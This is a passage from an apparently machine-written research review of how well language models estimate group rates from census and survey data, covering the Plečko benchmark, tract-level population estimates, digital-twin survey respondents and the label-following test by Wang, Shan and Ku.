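### Do different models get the same people wrong?

Using several models might protect a researcher against the gaps in any one of them if their gaps differ. Ren and colleagues found considerable overlap at the level of whole tasks. GPT-4o mini's AUC explained about half the variation in Llama's across datasets, and the two models' results resembled each other more than either resembled XGBoost's. A second language model is therefore a less independent check than a statistical model would be.

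Models also often make the same individual errors, at least on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four choices each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

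This measure doesn't work for the income question, which has only two answers, because two wrong models always agree. A researcher has to check instead whether the models are wrong about the same people, but census data complicates this check. Of the 1,000 people with identical profiles, 300 earn over $50,000. Two models that answer "below" for everyone are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would have 90 errors in common. Instead, they have all 300 in common because each gave the most likely answer.

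In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examine models' answers to exam questions much like those Kim and colleagues used. Most of the excess agreement between models disappeared once the analysis allowed for some questions being harder for every model. A few pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

But the adjustment can also hide real similarity. Jo and colleagues fitted 57 conventional models to the ACS income task, 40 of them random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they analysed only the forests, the errors looked independent, because anyone all the forests got wrong counted as a hard case. The forests' shared errors became visible after the researchers added other kinds of model, including 25 artificial ones that made mistakes at random.

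Unlike exam questions, census data let researchers avoid this problem. With millions of records, they can estimate how often people with a given profile earn over $50,000, and so how hard each case is to predict, without using the models being tested.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, by Gorecki and Hardt, is the main evidence for language models on tasks like this one. It found that the models made similar decisions but rarely all rejected the same person. According to the code page from socialfoundations, the comparison keeps only models with accuracy within 0.05 of the best. That makes the disagreement between models more convincing, since weak models would have added to it just by making more mistakes.

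A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gave a worse result. Each of 20 employers ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen interviewees at random. But the employers all had the same job description, so some of those applicants may just have been poor candidates whom any competent recruiter would reject.

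## Asking models for rates in population groups

A model can't reliably give someone a calibrated probability unless it can estimate how common the outcome is among people like them. Researchers can test this ability by asking the model for group rates directly. This is a cleaner test than grading individual predictions, because differences between people with the same profile no longer count against the model.

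In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of questions about rates in population groups and concluded that language models don't contain this kind of information. That conclusion seems too strong, since the best scores nearly doubled when they asked for the same rates in a different way.

### The benchmark

The benchmark draws on ten sources of American data. One is the 2023 ACS, and the others cover health, drug use, household finances, political views, degrees, occupations and arrests. Each task pairs an outcome with one or more facts about people, such as salary by age. Of the 169 tasks, 75 use one fact to define the groups and 94 use two to five.

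Twelve of the 75 tasks come from the ACS. They cover employment status, type of employer, salary and education, each by sex, race and age. None of the 94 tasks with several facts come from the ACS; they cover yes/no outcomes, such as diabetes, health insurance and home ownership, from four other surveys.

The researchers calculated rates for groups defined by one fact by counting people in the data. Finer groups can contain very few people, so they estimated the true rates for those with LightGBM, a decision-tree method similar to XGBoost. Some of a language model's apparent error on the finer groups may therefore be error in the LightGBM estimates.

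They questioned the models in two ways. One was to ask the survey question about a described person, for example whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered choices. The model's rate is the rescaled probability of "yes", averaged over the orders of the choices to cancel the model's bias toward the choice labeled A.

The other was to ask for the percentage. The researchers asked the model how probable it is that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and gave it 22 lettered choices: 0%, twenty ranges of five percentage points, and 100%. They took the model's most probable letter and used the middle of its range, so "20%–25%" counts as 22.5%. They did not vary the order of these choices, so a preference for particular letters could have affected the answers.

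### How the score works

For a yes/no outcome, the model's error is in effect the average gap between its rate and the true rate, with larger groups counting for more. The score compares this with the error of an uninformed baseline:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / baseline's error)

A score of 0 means that the model's rates are no more accurate than a baseline, and negative scores count as 0. The baseline is normally the uniform one. For yes/no outcomes, the researchers also try the majority-class baseline, a rate of 0% or 100% for everyone, and use whichever of the two has the smaller error. A score of 100 means that the model's rates are statistically indistinguishable from those in the data. To set that level, the researchers resample each dataset many times and measure how much its rates vary by chance.

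In an invented example in the style of the ACS, the task is to give the share of people earning over $50,000 in each of three equal-sized groups.

| | True rate | 50% for everyone | 0% for everyone | Model, posing the question | Model, asking for the percentage | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No college | 10% | 50% | 0% | 2% | 27.5% | 30% |
| Some college | 25% | 50% | 0% | 10% | 42.5% | 30% |
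| Bachelor's degree | 55% | 50% | 0% | 90% | 72.5% | 30% |
| Average error, in points | | 23.3 | 30.0 | 19.3 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Score | | 0 | 0 | 17 | 25 | 29 |

Answering 50% for every group gives a smaller error than answering 0%, so it is the baseline that scores zero. When the researcher asks the question, the model exaggerates, as instruction-tuned models did on the real income task. Its error is 19.3, compared with 23.3 for the baseline, so it scores 100 × (1 − 19.3/23.3) = 17.

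A model could even have the exact rate for each group and score 0. This would happen if it put all its probability on the more likely answer, as it should in an exam. It would answer "below" for the first two groups and "above" for people with degrees, and its average error would be 26.7 points, worse than giving 50% for everyone. A low score from posing the question can therefore mean that the letter probabilities don't reflect what the model has learned.

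The zero point also depends heavily on the outcome. If 92% of people have health insurance, predicting that everyone has it is off by 8 points on average, so a model with an average error of 8 points scores 0. In the income example, a model with the same error would score 66.

On questions with more than two answers, the only baseline is the uniform one, which is often easy to beat. Suppose four types of employer have real shares of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and a model estimates 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. The total variation distance is 0.20, which gives a score of 56, while an error of the same size on the insurance question would score 0.

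### The effect of how the researchers asked

These are the best average scores that any model reached:

| | Groups defined by one fact | Groups defined by two to five facts |
|---|---|---|
| Posing the question | 22 | 17 |
| Asking for the percentage | 41 | 33 |

The models had not changed in between, so the way the question was posed must have hidden much of the information they had. Cruz and colleagues' results on income are consistent with this, since most models' probabilities became better calibrated when the prompt asked for a number. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar gap for opinions. Models could describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they could produce answers that followed it, and token probabilities could substantially understate their abilities.

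The best score, 41, is still poor. On a yes/no question where the uniform baseline is off by 23 points, that score would mean an average error of about 14 points. Estimates that far off are of little use for telling whether someone's chance is 10% or 25%.

Models did relatively well on the ACS questions and on those about arrests, degrees and occupations. For the last three topics, the source agencies publish the statistics the tasks ask for, so models may have seen them in training. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in two models by checking whether scores were related to how concentrated the answer probabilities were, and found no relation. The ACS tasks may also have a zero point that is easier to beat, because employment status, employer, salary and education presumably have more than two possible answers. The high ACS scores are therefore weak evidence that models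 have better information about work and schooling than about health.

Scores did not clearly fall as the number of facts rose from two to five, but only three tasks used all five. Caution about sensitive topics doesn't seem to explain the low scores either, since most models did only slightly worse on the 118 tasks that mention sex or race than on the other 51.

### Why the overall average is hard to beat

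Plečko and colleagues also calculated that a predictor that always gave the overall average, whatever the group, would score 46. This figure covers the 63 of the 94 tasks with several facts on which they tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and none of those 63 uses an ACS question. They argue that every model would score close to 0 if this baseline were the zero point, and they take this as further confirmation that models lack robust information about rates.

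The comparison favors the baseline, which takes the overall rate from the data, while a model has to estimate it. In the income example, the model's percentages are 17.5 points too high for every group, so the differences between groups are exactly right. The model still scores only 25, while the overall average, which ignores schooling, scores 29. The model is the better choice for estimating how much a degree matters, but the average is better for counting high earners.

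The comparison of averages also doesn't establish that every model would score close to 0 if the overall average were the zero point. Suppose the overall average scores 80 on one task and 12 on another, and a model scores 40 on both. The model has the lower mean, 40 against 46, but scores higher on the second task. With the overall average as the zero point, it would score 0 on the first task and 32 on the second, for a mean of 16. Finding out how much of a model's score would remain requires comparing it with the overall average on each task.

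The models may still be bad at differences between groups. Da Silva and colleagues' study of attitudes scored those differences separately, as "structure", and this was the weakest of the three components in 159 of 164 combinations. Plečko and colleagues report a single score, so we can't tell whether a poor result comes from this fault or from an error in the overall level, which a published total could largely correct.

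### Web access and further training

Plečko and colleagues tested whether web access would help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0. It scored 0 on all of them again.

That result covers only 11 tasks: eight about marijuana, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes. Some covered combinations, such as marijuana use by education, sex and race, that may not appear on any web page. The score also can't go below 0, so a model could halve its error and still show no improvement. None of the tasks came from the ACS, for which the Census Bureau publishes many tables by age, sex and race.

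The researchers also tried to teach two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the right rates. They took real records from a drug-use survey and a health survey, had another model turn each record into a short life story, and trained the small models on 2,500 stories from each survey. The benefits were small and inconsistent. When asked for percentages on the 33 drug-use tasks with several facts, both models scored exactly 0 before and after training.

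Life stories are an inefficient way to teach rates, though. Dividing 2,500 people by age, sex, race and education leaves few in each group, and much of a story is about something else. One story, about a 22-year-old who has never used drugs, dwells on his bookshop job and sketchbook. The experiment shows that a modest amount of such text wasn't enough for two small models, but it doesn't show that models can't learn rates from text.

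### How much a model's estimate is worth

Most of the models in the benchmark have public weights, and several are small. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better, but they date from April 2025. Evidence on other models comes from tests with different questions.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *OpenEstimate*, used a more intuitive measure than a score out of 100. They had models estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They chose the conditions defining each group at random, so that few of the answers would have been published. They compared each model's estimate with one based on a handful of people drawn from the same group.

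Overall, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on a sample of five people. For a proportion, the five-person estimate treats all rates as equally likely before adjusting to the sample. If the true rate is 30%, it misses by about 12 percentage points on average. That is too rough for a published statistic, but clearly better than no information.

The estimates did best on the health survey, which is also one of the benchmark's sources. For 74% of the health statistics, o4-mini's estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from five sampled people, and for 38% it was closer than an estimate from 30 people. Using o4-mini's estimate as the starting point for the five-person estimate, instead of starting with no prior information, improved the result for 70% of the health statistics. It made no difference with 30 people.

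### Newer models on ACS figures for places

The most recent evidence on ACS figures concerns places instead of kinds of people. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked nine combinations of model and reasoning effort for the population and median household income of 30 census tracts in and around Chicago. The prompt gave each tract's name, location and land area. These are the median errors for population:

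| Method | Median error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, depending on reasoning effort | 15–19% |
| Grok 4.7 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% |
| Regressions using land area, with or without location | 15–23% |
| County's average density × land area | 62% |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 did about as well as regressions fitted to all the other tracts in the county. They clearly beat GPT-4.1, one of the two strongest models in the benchmark, although 30 tracts is a small sample. Current models would therefore probably score higher on the benchmark than the models it tested.

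The models estimated these figures rather than recalling them. None of the main models' tract answers exactly matched any of four published figures for the same tract. In a larger follow-up with 300 tracts, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4 gave the county's exact 2020 population every time but almost never gave a tract's exact population.

Estimates made in this way can change with the wording of the prompt, even when the facts are the same. Census tracts consist of smaller areas called block groups, and 60 tracts in the follow-up had only one, so the tract and the block group were the same place. The models' population estimates were 17% to 29% lower when the prompt called the place a block group than when it called it a tract. The models seem to shift their estimates towards a typical size for the kind of area the prompt names. If they treat people similarly, the probability they estimate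 for someone might depend on whether the prompt calls her a teacher or a public employee with a degree, even when the rest of the profile makes the two descriptions equivalent.

The same weakness suggests a simple way to improve estimates, which is to ask about smaller areas and add up the answers. A tract's population is the sum of its block groups' populations, but when Shah and colleagues asked models about each area separately, the answers didn't add up. The summed estimates were more accurate than the direct ones. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.20 when the researchers asked about the tract, and by 1.14 when they added up its block groups. Asking about the tract 12 times and averaging the answers hardly helped.

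Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues (2026), in *Partition, Prompt, Aggregate*, found the same pattern for groups of people. An overall rate has to equal the average of the rates in its subgroups, weighted by their size:

overall rate = Σ (subgroup's share of the population × subgroup's rate)

Leading models often broke this rule. When the researchers combined a model's answers about narrow subgroups into an estimate for the whole population, the result was often closer to human data than the model's direct answer. The models evidently had information about subgroups that they did not use when asked for a total, so a bad answer about a population doesn't imply equally bad answers about the groups within it.

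### Models that can compute the rate

A model with access to a survey's records can calculate answers instead of estimating them. *LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 505 questions whose answers come from official reports on 17 American surveys. The models could read the data files and documentation and run code, but could not see the reports. The surveys don't include the ACS, but they do include the same editions of the health and drug-use surveys that the benchmark uses.

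GPT-5, a model from 2025, got 69% of the answers right, and GPT-5-mini got 41%. An answer counted as right if every number in it was within 5% of the published one or within one unit, such as one percentage point. This standard is far stricter than the benchmark's, on which a model could score 41 points with errors of 14 percentage points. The main obstacle was finding the right variables and weights in documentation that averaged 263,000 tokens, and more reasoning did not clearly help.

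*DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for scientific research, includes a component that downloads published ACS tables and PUMS records on request. A model with that tool could use the survey weights of the 46-year-old teachers in the PUMS file to calculate what share of them earn over $50,000. If it also had to match on schooling, hours, birthplace and marital status, it might find only a few records, or none. It would then have to fit a statistical model to the rest of the file.

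## Giving models a census record in place of the respondent's own profile

In most of the experiments so far, models had to match answers from the ACS. In *Necessary for What?*, a November 2026 study, Wang, Shan and Ku used ACS records as input instead. They had models predict people's answers to two opinion surveys, and in some runs they replaced the person's own profile with a stranger's from the ACS. The study tests how much it matters that the profile in the prompt belongs to the person whose answers the model is predicting, not whether models reproduce ACS answers.

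Survey firms now sell "digital twins", models that answer new questions on behalf of real panel members. The prompts for these models contain personal data, which can identify people even without names. Wang, Shan and Ku found that eight survey answers were enough to single out 18% of respondents in a public file, and that adding four demographic facts raised this to 90%. If a census record worked as well as the person's own profile, firms could leave that profile out of the prompt.

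### The surveys, profiles and models

The first survey is a 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality, from which the researchers used 1,000 respondents and 63 questions. The second is the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) module on national identity and citizenship, with 1,513 American respondents and 27 questions. For each question, the prompt contained the respondent's answers to eight other questions and one of these profiles:

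| Profile | Content |
|---|---|
| None | The country only |
| Own | The respondent's 15 recorded facts |
| Another respondent's | The 15 facts of a randomly chosen respondent |
| Census | Ten facts about a random adult in the 2019 PUMS |
| Persona | Four facts about an invented American from a collection published by Nvidia |

The ten census facts are region, sex, age, schooling, race, citizenship, place of birth, marital status, employment and household income. The ACS has no counterpart for the other five Pew facts, three of which concern religion. The researchers drew the ACS adults in proportion to their weights, so the profiles resemble the country's adult population outside group quarters. They tried the census and persona profiles only on the Pew questions.

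They tested eleven instruction-tuned models with public weights and 7 to 72 billion parameters, and three commercial models (GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5) on the Pew data. For comparison, they fitted a logistic regression to other respondents' answers to each question, using the same eight answers and profile as inputs.

### What the person's own profile adds

Adding the respondent's own profile to the eight answers lowered the median model's Brier score for individual predictions by 3% on the Pew questions and 1% on the ISSP questions. The regression improved by even less, so there was little to gain from adding the profile.

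The Pew improvement was 0.026 on a Brier score that sums squared errors over all the choices. If that was a 3% improvement, the starting score was roughly 0.85. Giving every choice the same probability would score 0.75 on a four-choice question and 0.50 on a two-choice question. The typical model therefore seems to have predicted individuals worse than this uniform baseline, even when given eight of their answers. A model can score that badly only if it is often confident and wrong.

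Population estimates were also poor. When the models had no profile, the total variation distance between their answers and the real ones was between 22 and 51 percentage points, compared with about 2 for the regression. Adding the respondent's own profile reduced this distance by less than one point in the median model.

The profile helped most with comparisons between groups. Wang, Shan and Ku listed every pair of groups whose real answers differed by at least five percentage points and by more than chance would explain. They found 1,281 such differences in the Pew data and 1,268 in the ISSP data. A model reproduces a difference if its own answers pass the same test in the same direction. On the Pew questions, the median model reproduced 23% of the differences without a profile and 42% with the respondent's own profile. The regression reproduced 42% without the profile and 82% with it.

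### What survives when an ACS record replaces the profile

These are the median results for the eleven open models on the Pew questions. Gains are relative to a prompt with no profile, so a negative gain means the profile made predictions worse.

| Profile | Gain in individual Brier score | Gain in population distance (points) | Group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 23% |
| Own, ten facts | 0.025 | 1.1 | 40% |
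| ACS record, ten facts | −0.014 | 0.8 | 13% |
| Another respondent's, ten facts | −0.020 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Own, four facts | 0.013 | 0.8 | 31% |
| Persona, four facts | −0.015 | 0.8 | 18% |

When models received an ACS record instead of the respondent's own profile, about three-quarters of the improvement in population estimates remained. But the improvement was tiny compared with the remaining error, and the ACS record made the estimates worse in three of the eleven models.

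A stranger's profile seems to help because a population estimate depends mainly on having a realistic mix of profiles, which a weighted sample of ACS records provides. In an extra experiment, seven of the models received profiles but no earlier answers. Respondents' own profiles improved the Pew population estimates by 10.24 points, and shuffled profiles improved them by 10.21. These figures had to be almost the same. When the profile is the only information about a person in the prompt, shuffling the profiles gives the same set of prompts in a different order, so the average answer hardly changes.

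A comparison between groups depends on who gets which profile. If the researcher compares rich and poor respondents but the model saw a random stranger's income for each of them, the profiles can't contribute to the difference. They can also pull the predictions away from what the person's own answers would have suggested. The models reproduced fewer differences with the ACS record than with no profile, and the record did not reduce the average error in the size of the differences for any of the eleven models. Another Pew respondent's profile did about as badly, so the problem isn't specific to census data.

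Results from the commercial models complicate the finding for populations, because in at least one stronger model a census record was a poor substitute for the respondent's own profile even when estimating population totals. Ten facts from the respondent's own profile brought GPT-6.1 Terra's estimates 2.1 points closer to the survey, while an ACS record brought them only 0.4 points closer, which was not statistically significant. In the other two models, the two kinds of profile had about the same effect. Both brought Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates about 0.5 points closer, and both made GPT-4.1's worse, by 0.7 points with the respondent's own facts and 0.8 with an ACS record.

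### A test for label-following

Label-following means relying more on the group label in the prompt than on the description of the individual. Wang, Shan and Ku devised a test for it that uses the shuffled profiles. In an invented example, a model predicts whether four people own stocks. Ann and Ben have high incomes, and Cara and Dev have low ones.

When each prompt contains the person's own profile, the model gives Ann and Ben each a probability of 0.70 and Cara and Dev each 0.10, a difference of 60 percentage points between the income groups. If the real difference is also 60 points, the model appears to represent both groups well.

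The researcher then gives each person someone else's profile but leaves their earlier answers in the prompt:

| Person | Own income | Profile in the prompt | Income in the prompt | Predicted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | High | Ben's | High | 0.70 |
| Ben | High | Dev's | Low | 0.20 |
| Cara | Low | Ann's | High | 0.60 |
| Dev | Low | Cara's | Low | 0.10 |

The researcher then groups these four predictions in two ways. Grouping by the people's own incomes gives averages of 0.45 for Ann and Ben and 0.35 for Cara and Dev, a difference of 10 points. Grouping by the income in the prompt gives averages of 0.65 for Ann and Cara and 0.15 for Ben and Dev, a difference of 50 points. Most of the original 60 points therefore came from the income in the prompt, and only 10 came from the people's own answers.

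As a control, the researcher applies the second grouping to predictions made without a profile. If the model predicts 0.45 each for Ann and Ben and 0.35 each for Cara and Dev, then Ann and Cara average 0.40, and so do Ben and Dev. The difference between the groups disappears, as it should, because the model was never given the labels.

The real results followed this pattern. With shuffled profiles, the median model reproduced 36% of the Pew differences when the researchers grouped people by the profile in the prompt, and 12% when they grouped them by their own characteristics. For the ISSP, the figures were 25% and 12%. The control reproduced about 1%.

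One of the Pew questions was about owning stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. Respondents with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own them than those with incomes between $30,000 and $50,000. With shuffled profiles, the median model's predictions for these two income groups differed by 51 points when respondents were grouped by the income in the prompt, but by only 2 points when they were grouped by their actual income.

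### Why matching known differences is weak evidence

Researchers often validate artificial respondents by checking that they reproduce known differences between groups. A lookup table would pass that check. If 60% of high earners and 15% of low earners own stocks, a program that prints 0.60 or 0.15 according to income reproduces the difference exactly, but it can't identify which high earners own stocks. It would also predict no difference between a high earner who saves every month and one who is deep in debt. The program would pass validation but give wrong results to a researcher studying anything other than the labels in the profile.

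Following the labels can be reasonable, however. A sensible forecaster who reads that someone earns $120,000 should expect that person to own more stock than average. The regression also followed the labels when the researchers gave it shuffled profiles, but it made more use of people's own answers than the median model did. When people were grouped by their own characteristics, the regression reproduced 27% of the Pew differences, compared with 12% for the median model. On the ISSP questions it reproduced only 15%, so the evidence that models underuse the person's answers is much weaker there.

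The test is also artificial, because the false profile may contradict the person's true answers. With the answers alone, the median model reproduced 23% of the Pew differences, so it evidently got some information from them. The stranger's profile then overrode part of that information. A model given a consistent record might use the person's answers more than the shuffled test suggests.

Digital twins built from much longer records have a similar weakness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins based on a person's full record with twins based only on demographics. The average gap between the two sets of answers was 0.132, compared with 0.252 between the full twins and the real people. Part of the difference between these gaps is expected, because two versions of one model tend to answer alike and people's answers vary randomly. The accuracy figures summarised in *Synthetic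 Personalities* (2026) are better evidence of the weakness. Across 164 outcomes, accuracy was 0.748 for the full twins, 0.746 for the demographic twins and 0.734 for a model told nothing about the person. The full record added little to the demographics, and the demographics added little to a guess at the typical answer.

### Which differences models keep and which they lose

Wang, Shan and Ku also divided the 63 Pew questions into 15 about people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, and 48 about their attitudes, such as what the government should provide. Given the respondent's own profile, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77% respectively, so the inputs contained enough information to predict most differences of both kinds.

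The next table gives the share of differences reproduced for some of the characteristics that defined the groups. The language model figures combine all eleven models.

| Groups defined by | Models, circumstances | Models, attitudes | Regression, circumstances | Regression, attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household income | 83% | 42% | 99% | 83% |
| Education | 84% | 28% | 97% | 75% |
| Race or ethnicity | 82% | 46% | 94% | 86% |
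| Age | 59% | 23% | 96% | 82% |
| Religious affiliation | 58% | 18% | 78% | 77% |
| Religious attendance | 30% | 20% | 71% | 80% |

Among differences of at least 20 points, the median model reproduced 92% of those in circumstances and 34% of those in attitudes, so the size of the differences doesn't explain the gap.

Models lost most of these differences by flattening them, making groups look more alike than they are. For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than White respondents to think the federal government should not prioritise reducing economic inequality. The regression put the two groups 17 points apart, but seven of the eleven models put them within five points of each other, even though the prompt stated the person's race.

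Models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models predicted that atheists were more likely to say so. On the ISSP questions, respondents of Mexican origin were more likely than those of English origin to consider American ancestry important for being truly American, but six models predicted that they would be less likely to.

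The models did worst on differences by religion and ethnic origin. For each difference, the researchers divided the model's figure by the real one, so a ratio of 1 means the right size and a negative ratio means the wrong direction. For religious affiliation, the median ratio was 0.63 for circumstances and 0.00 for attitudes. A median of zero means the models got the direction wrong about as often as right. On the ISSP questions, the median for ethnic origin was 0.01. Of the ethnic differences large and clear enough in the models' answers to count, almost half were in the wrong direction, compared with about one in nine across all characteristics.

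Flattening varied widely between models. Across all the Pew differences, the median ratio was 0.01 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.85 for Gemma 4 31B, which was closer to the real size than the regression's 0.74. Gemma still reproduced only 60% of the differences, so it must have made many of them far too large or too small. Its main problem was getting particular differences wrong rather than making all groups alike.

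### When models exaggerate instead

Pew's own test of digital twins found the opposite of flattening, with artificial respondents tending to exaggerate differences between groups and to make some answers nearly universal (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that Pew's result could differ from theirs because Pew took one answer per person, whereas they averaged probabilities.

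That explanation also assumes that the model's written answers vary less than its probabilities imply. One answer per person exaggerates differences between groups to the extent that this is true. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 for everyone in one group and 0.4 for everyone in another. Averaging the probabilities gives a difference of 20 points, and drawing each person's answer at random from them gives about the same. The difference becomes 100 points only if the model always writes its most likely answer.

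The labels in the profile could also matter. The profiles that produced flattening didn't include party identification, which probably has the most familiar stereotypes about political opinions. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) included it in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*. They had about 30 models answer 30 policy questions as respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large American political survey, and concluded that the models relied heavily on partisan stereotypes.

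The most accurate model, Claude 3 Haiku, matched 72% of individual answers. The error rates in the paper imply that the majority-class baseline was right 57% of the time. If that baseline always predicts the single most common answer across all 30 questions, a baseline that predicts the most common answer to each question would be harder to beat.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors in estimating support for each policy fit the stereotyping account. Its average error was 18 points for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans, but only 10 for everyone together. The overall error can be that small only if errors in different groups often went in opposite directions and cancelled out, as they would if the model made Democrats too liberal and Republicans too conservative.

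Every model Shor and colleagues compared made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats. In newer work, Pew also found that the digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026).

Shor and colleagues also say that performance deteriorated substantially for rare groups such as Black Republicans. Their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo only partly support this. The model's average error was slightly lower for the 121 Black Republicans (27 points) than for White Republicans (29 points). But it identified the majority position of Black Republicans on only half of the questions, compared with 83% for White Republicans. A model that predicts a typical Republican's answers regardless of race will more often put Black Republicans on the wrong side of questions where they disagree with the rest of their party.

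The paper is an unfinished draft. Its section on how the models weigh party against other characteristics has figures but no discussion, so the evidence for stereotyping is less complete than the conclusion suggests.

### What this suggests about factual surveys

ACS questions are about circumstances, so the results give some reason to hope that models would preserve group differences in a factual survey. This agrees with the income experiment, in which models ranked workers well from their occupation and schooling. But the inference is weak in several places.

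The division into circumstances and attitudes was exploratory, and the 15 questions about circumstances all concern personal finances. Only a few resemble ACS questions, such as whether the household has a mortgage. Four ask how often the person worries about matters such as debts and bills, which a census does not record. Savings and investments are also unusually closely tied to income, which was in the profile. Commuting time and moving home depend much less on the facts in an ACS profile, and models predicted them poorly in earlier tests.

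Much of the success with circumstances also came from labels. With shuffled profiles, the median model still reproduced 64% of the differences in circumstances when Wang, Shan and Ku grouped people by the profile in the prompt. A model could produce a reasonable table of savings by education from the general pattern that graduates have more savings, without being able to predict which graduates have them. It could also get the level wrong for every group, since a difference counts as reproduced if it has the right direction and is large enough.

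*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models' answers with ten American and Canadian surveys on subjects including health, employment, crime and education. Using the survey's average answer for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups. The models understated differences between groups on some topics and exaggerated them on others. They missed these differences entirely on some questions about access to services and other lived experience, even though answers to such questions are closer to reports of fact than to opinions. The models were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.
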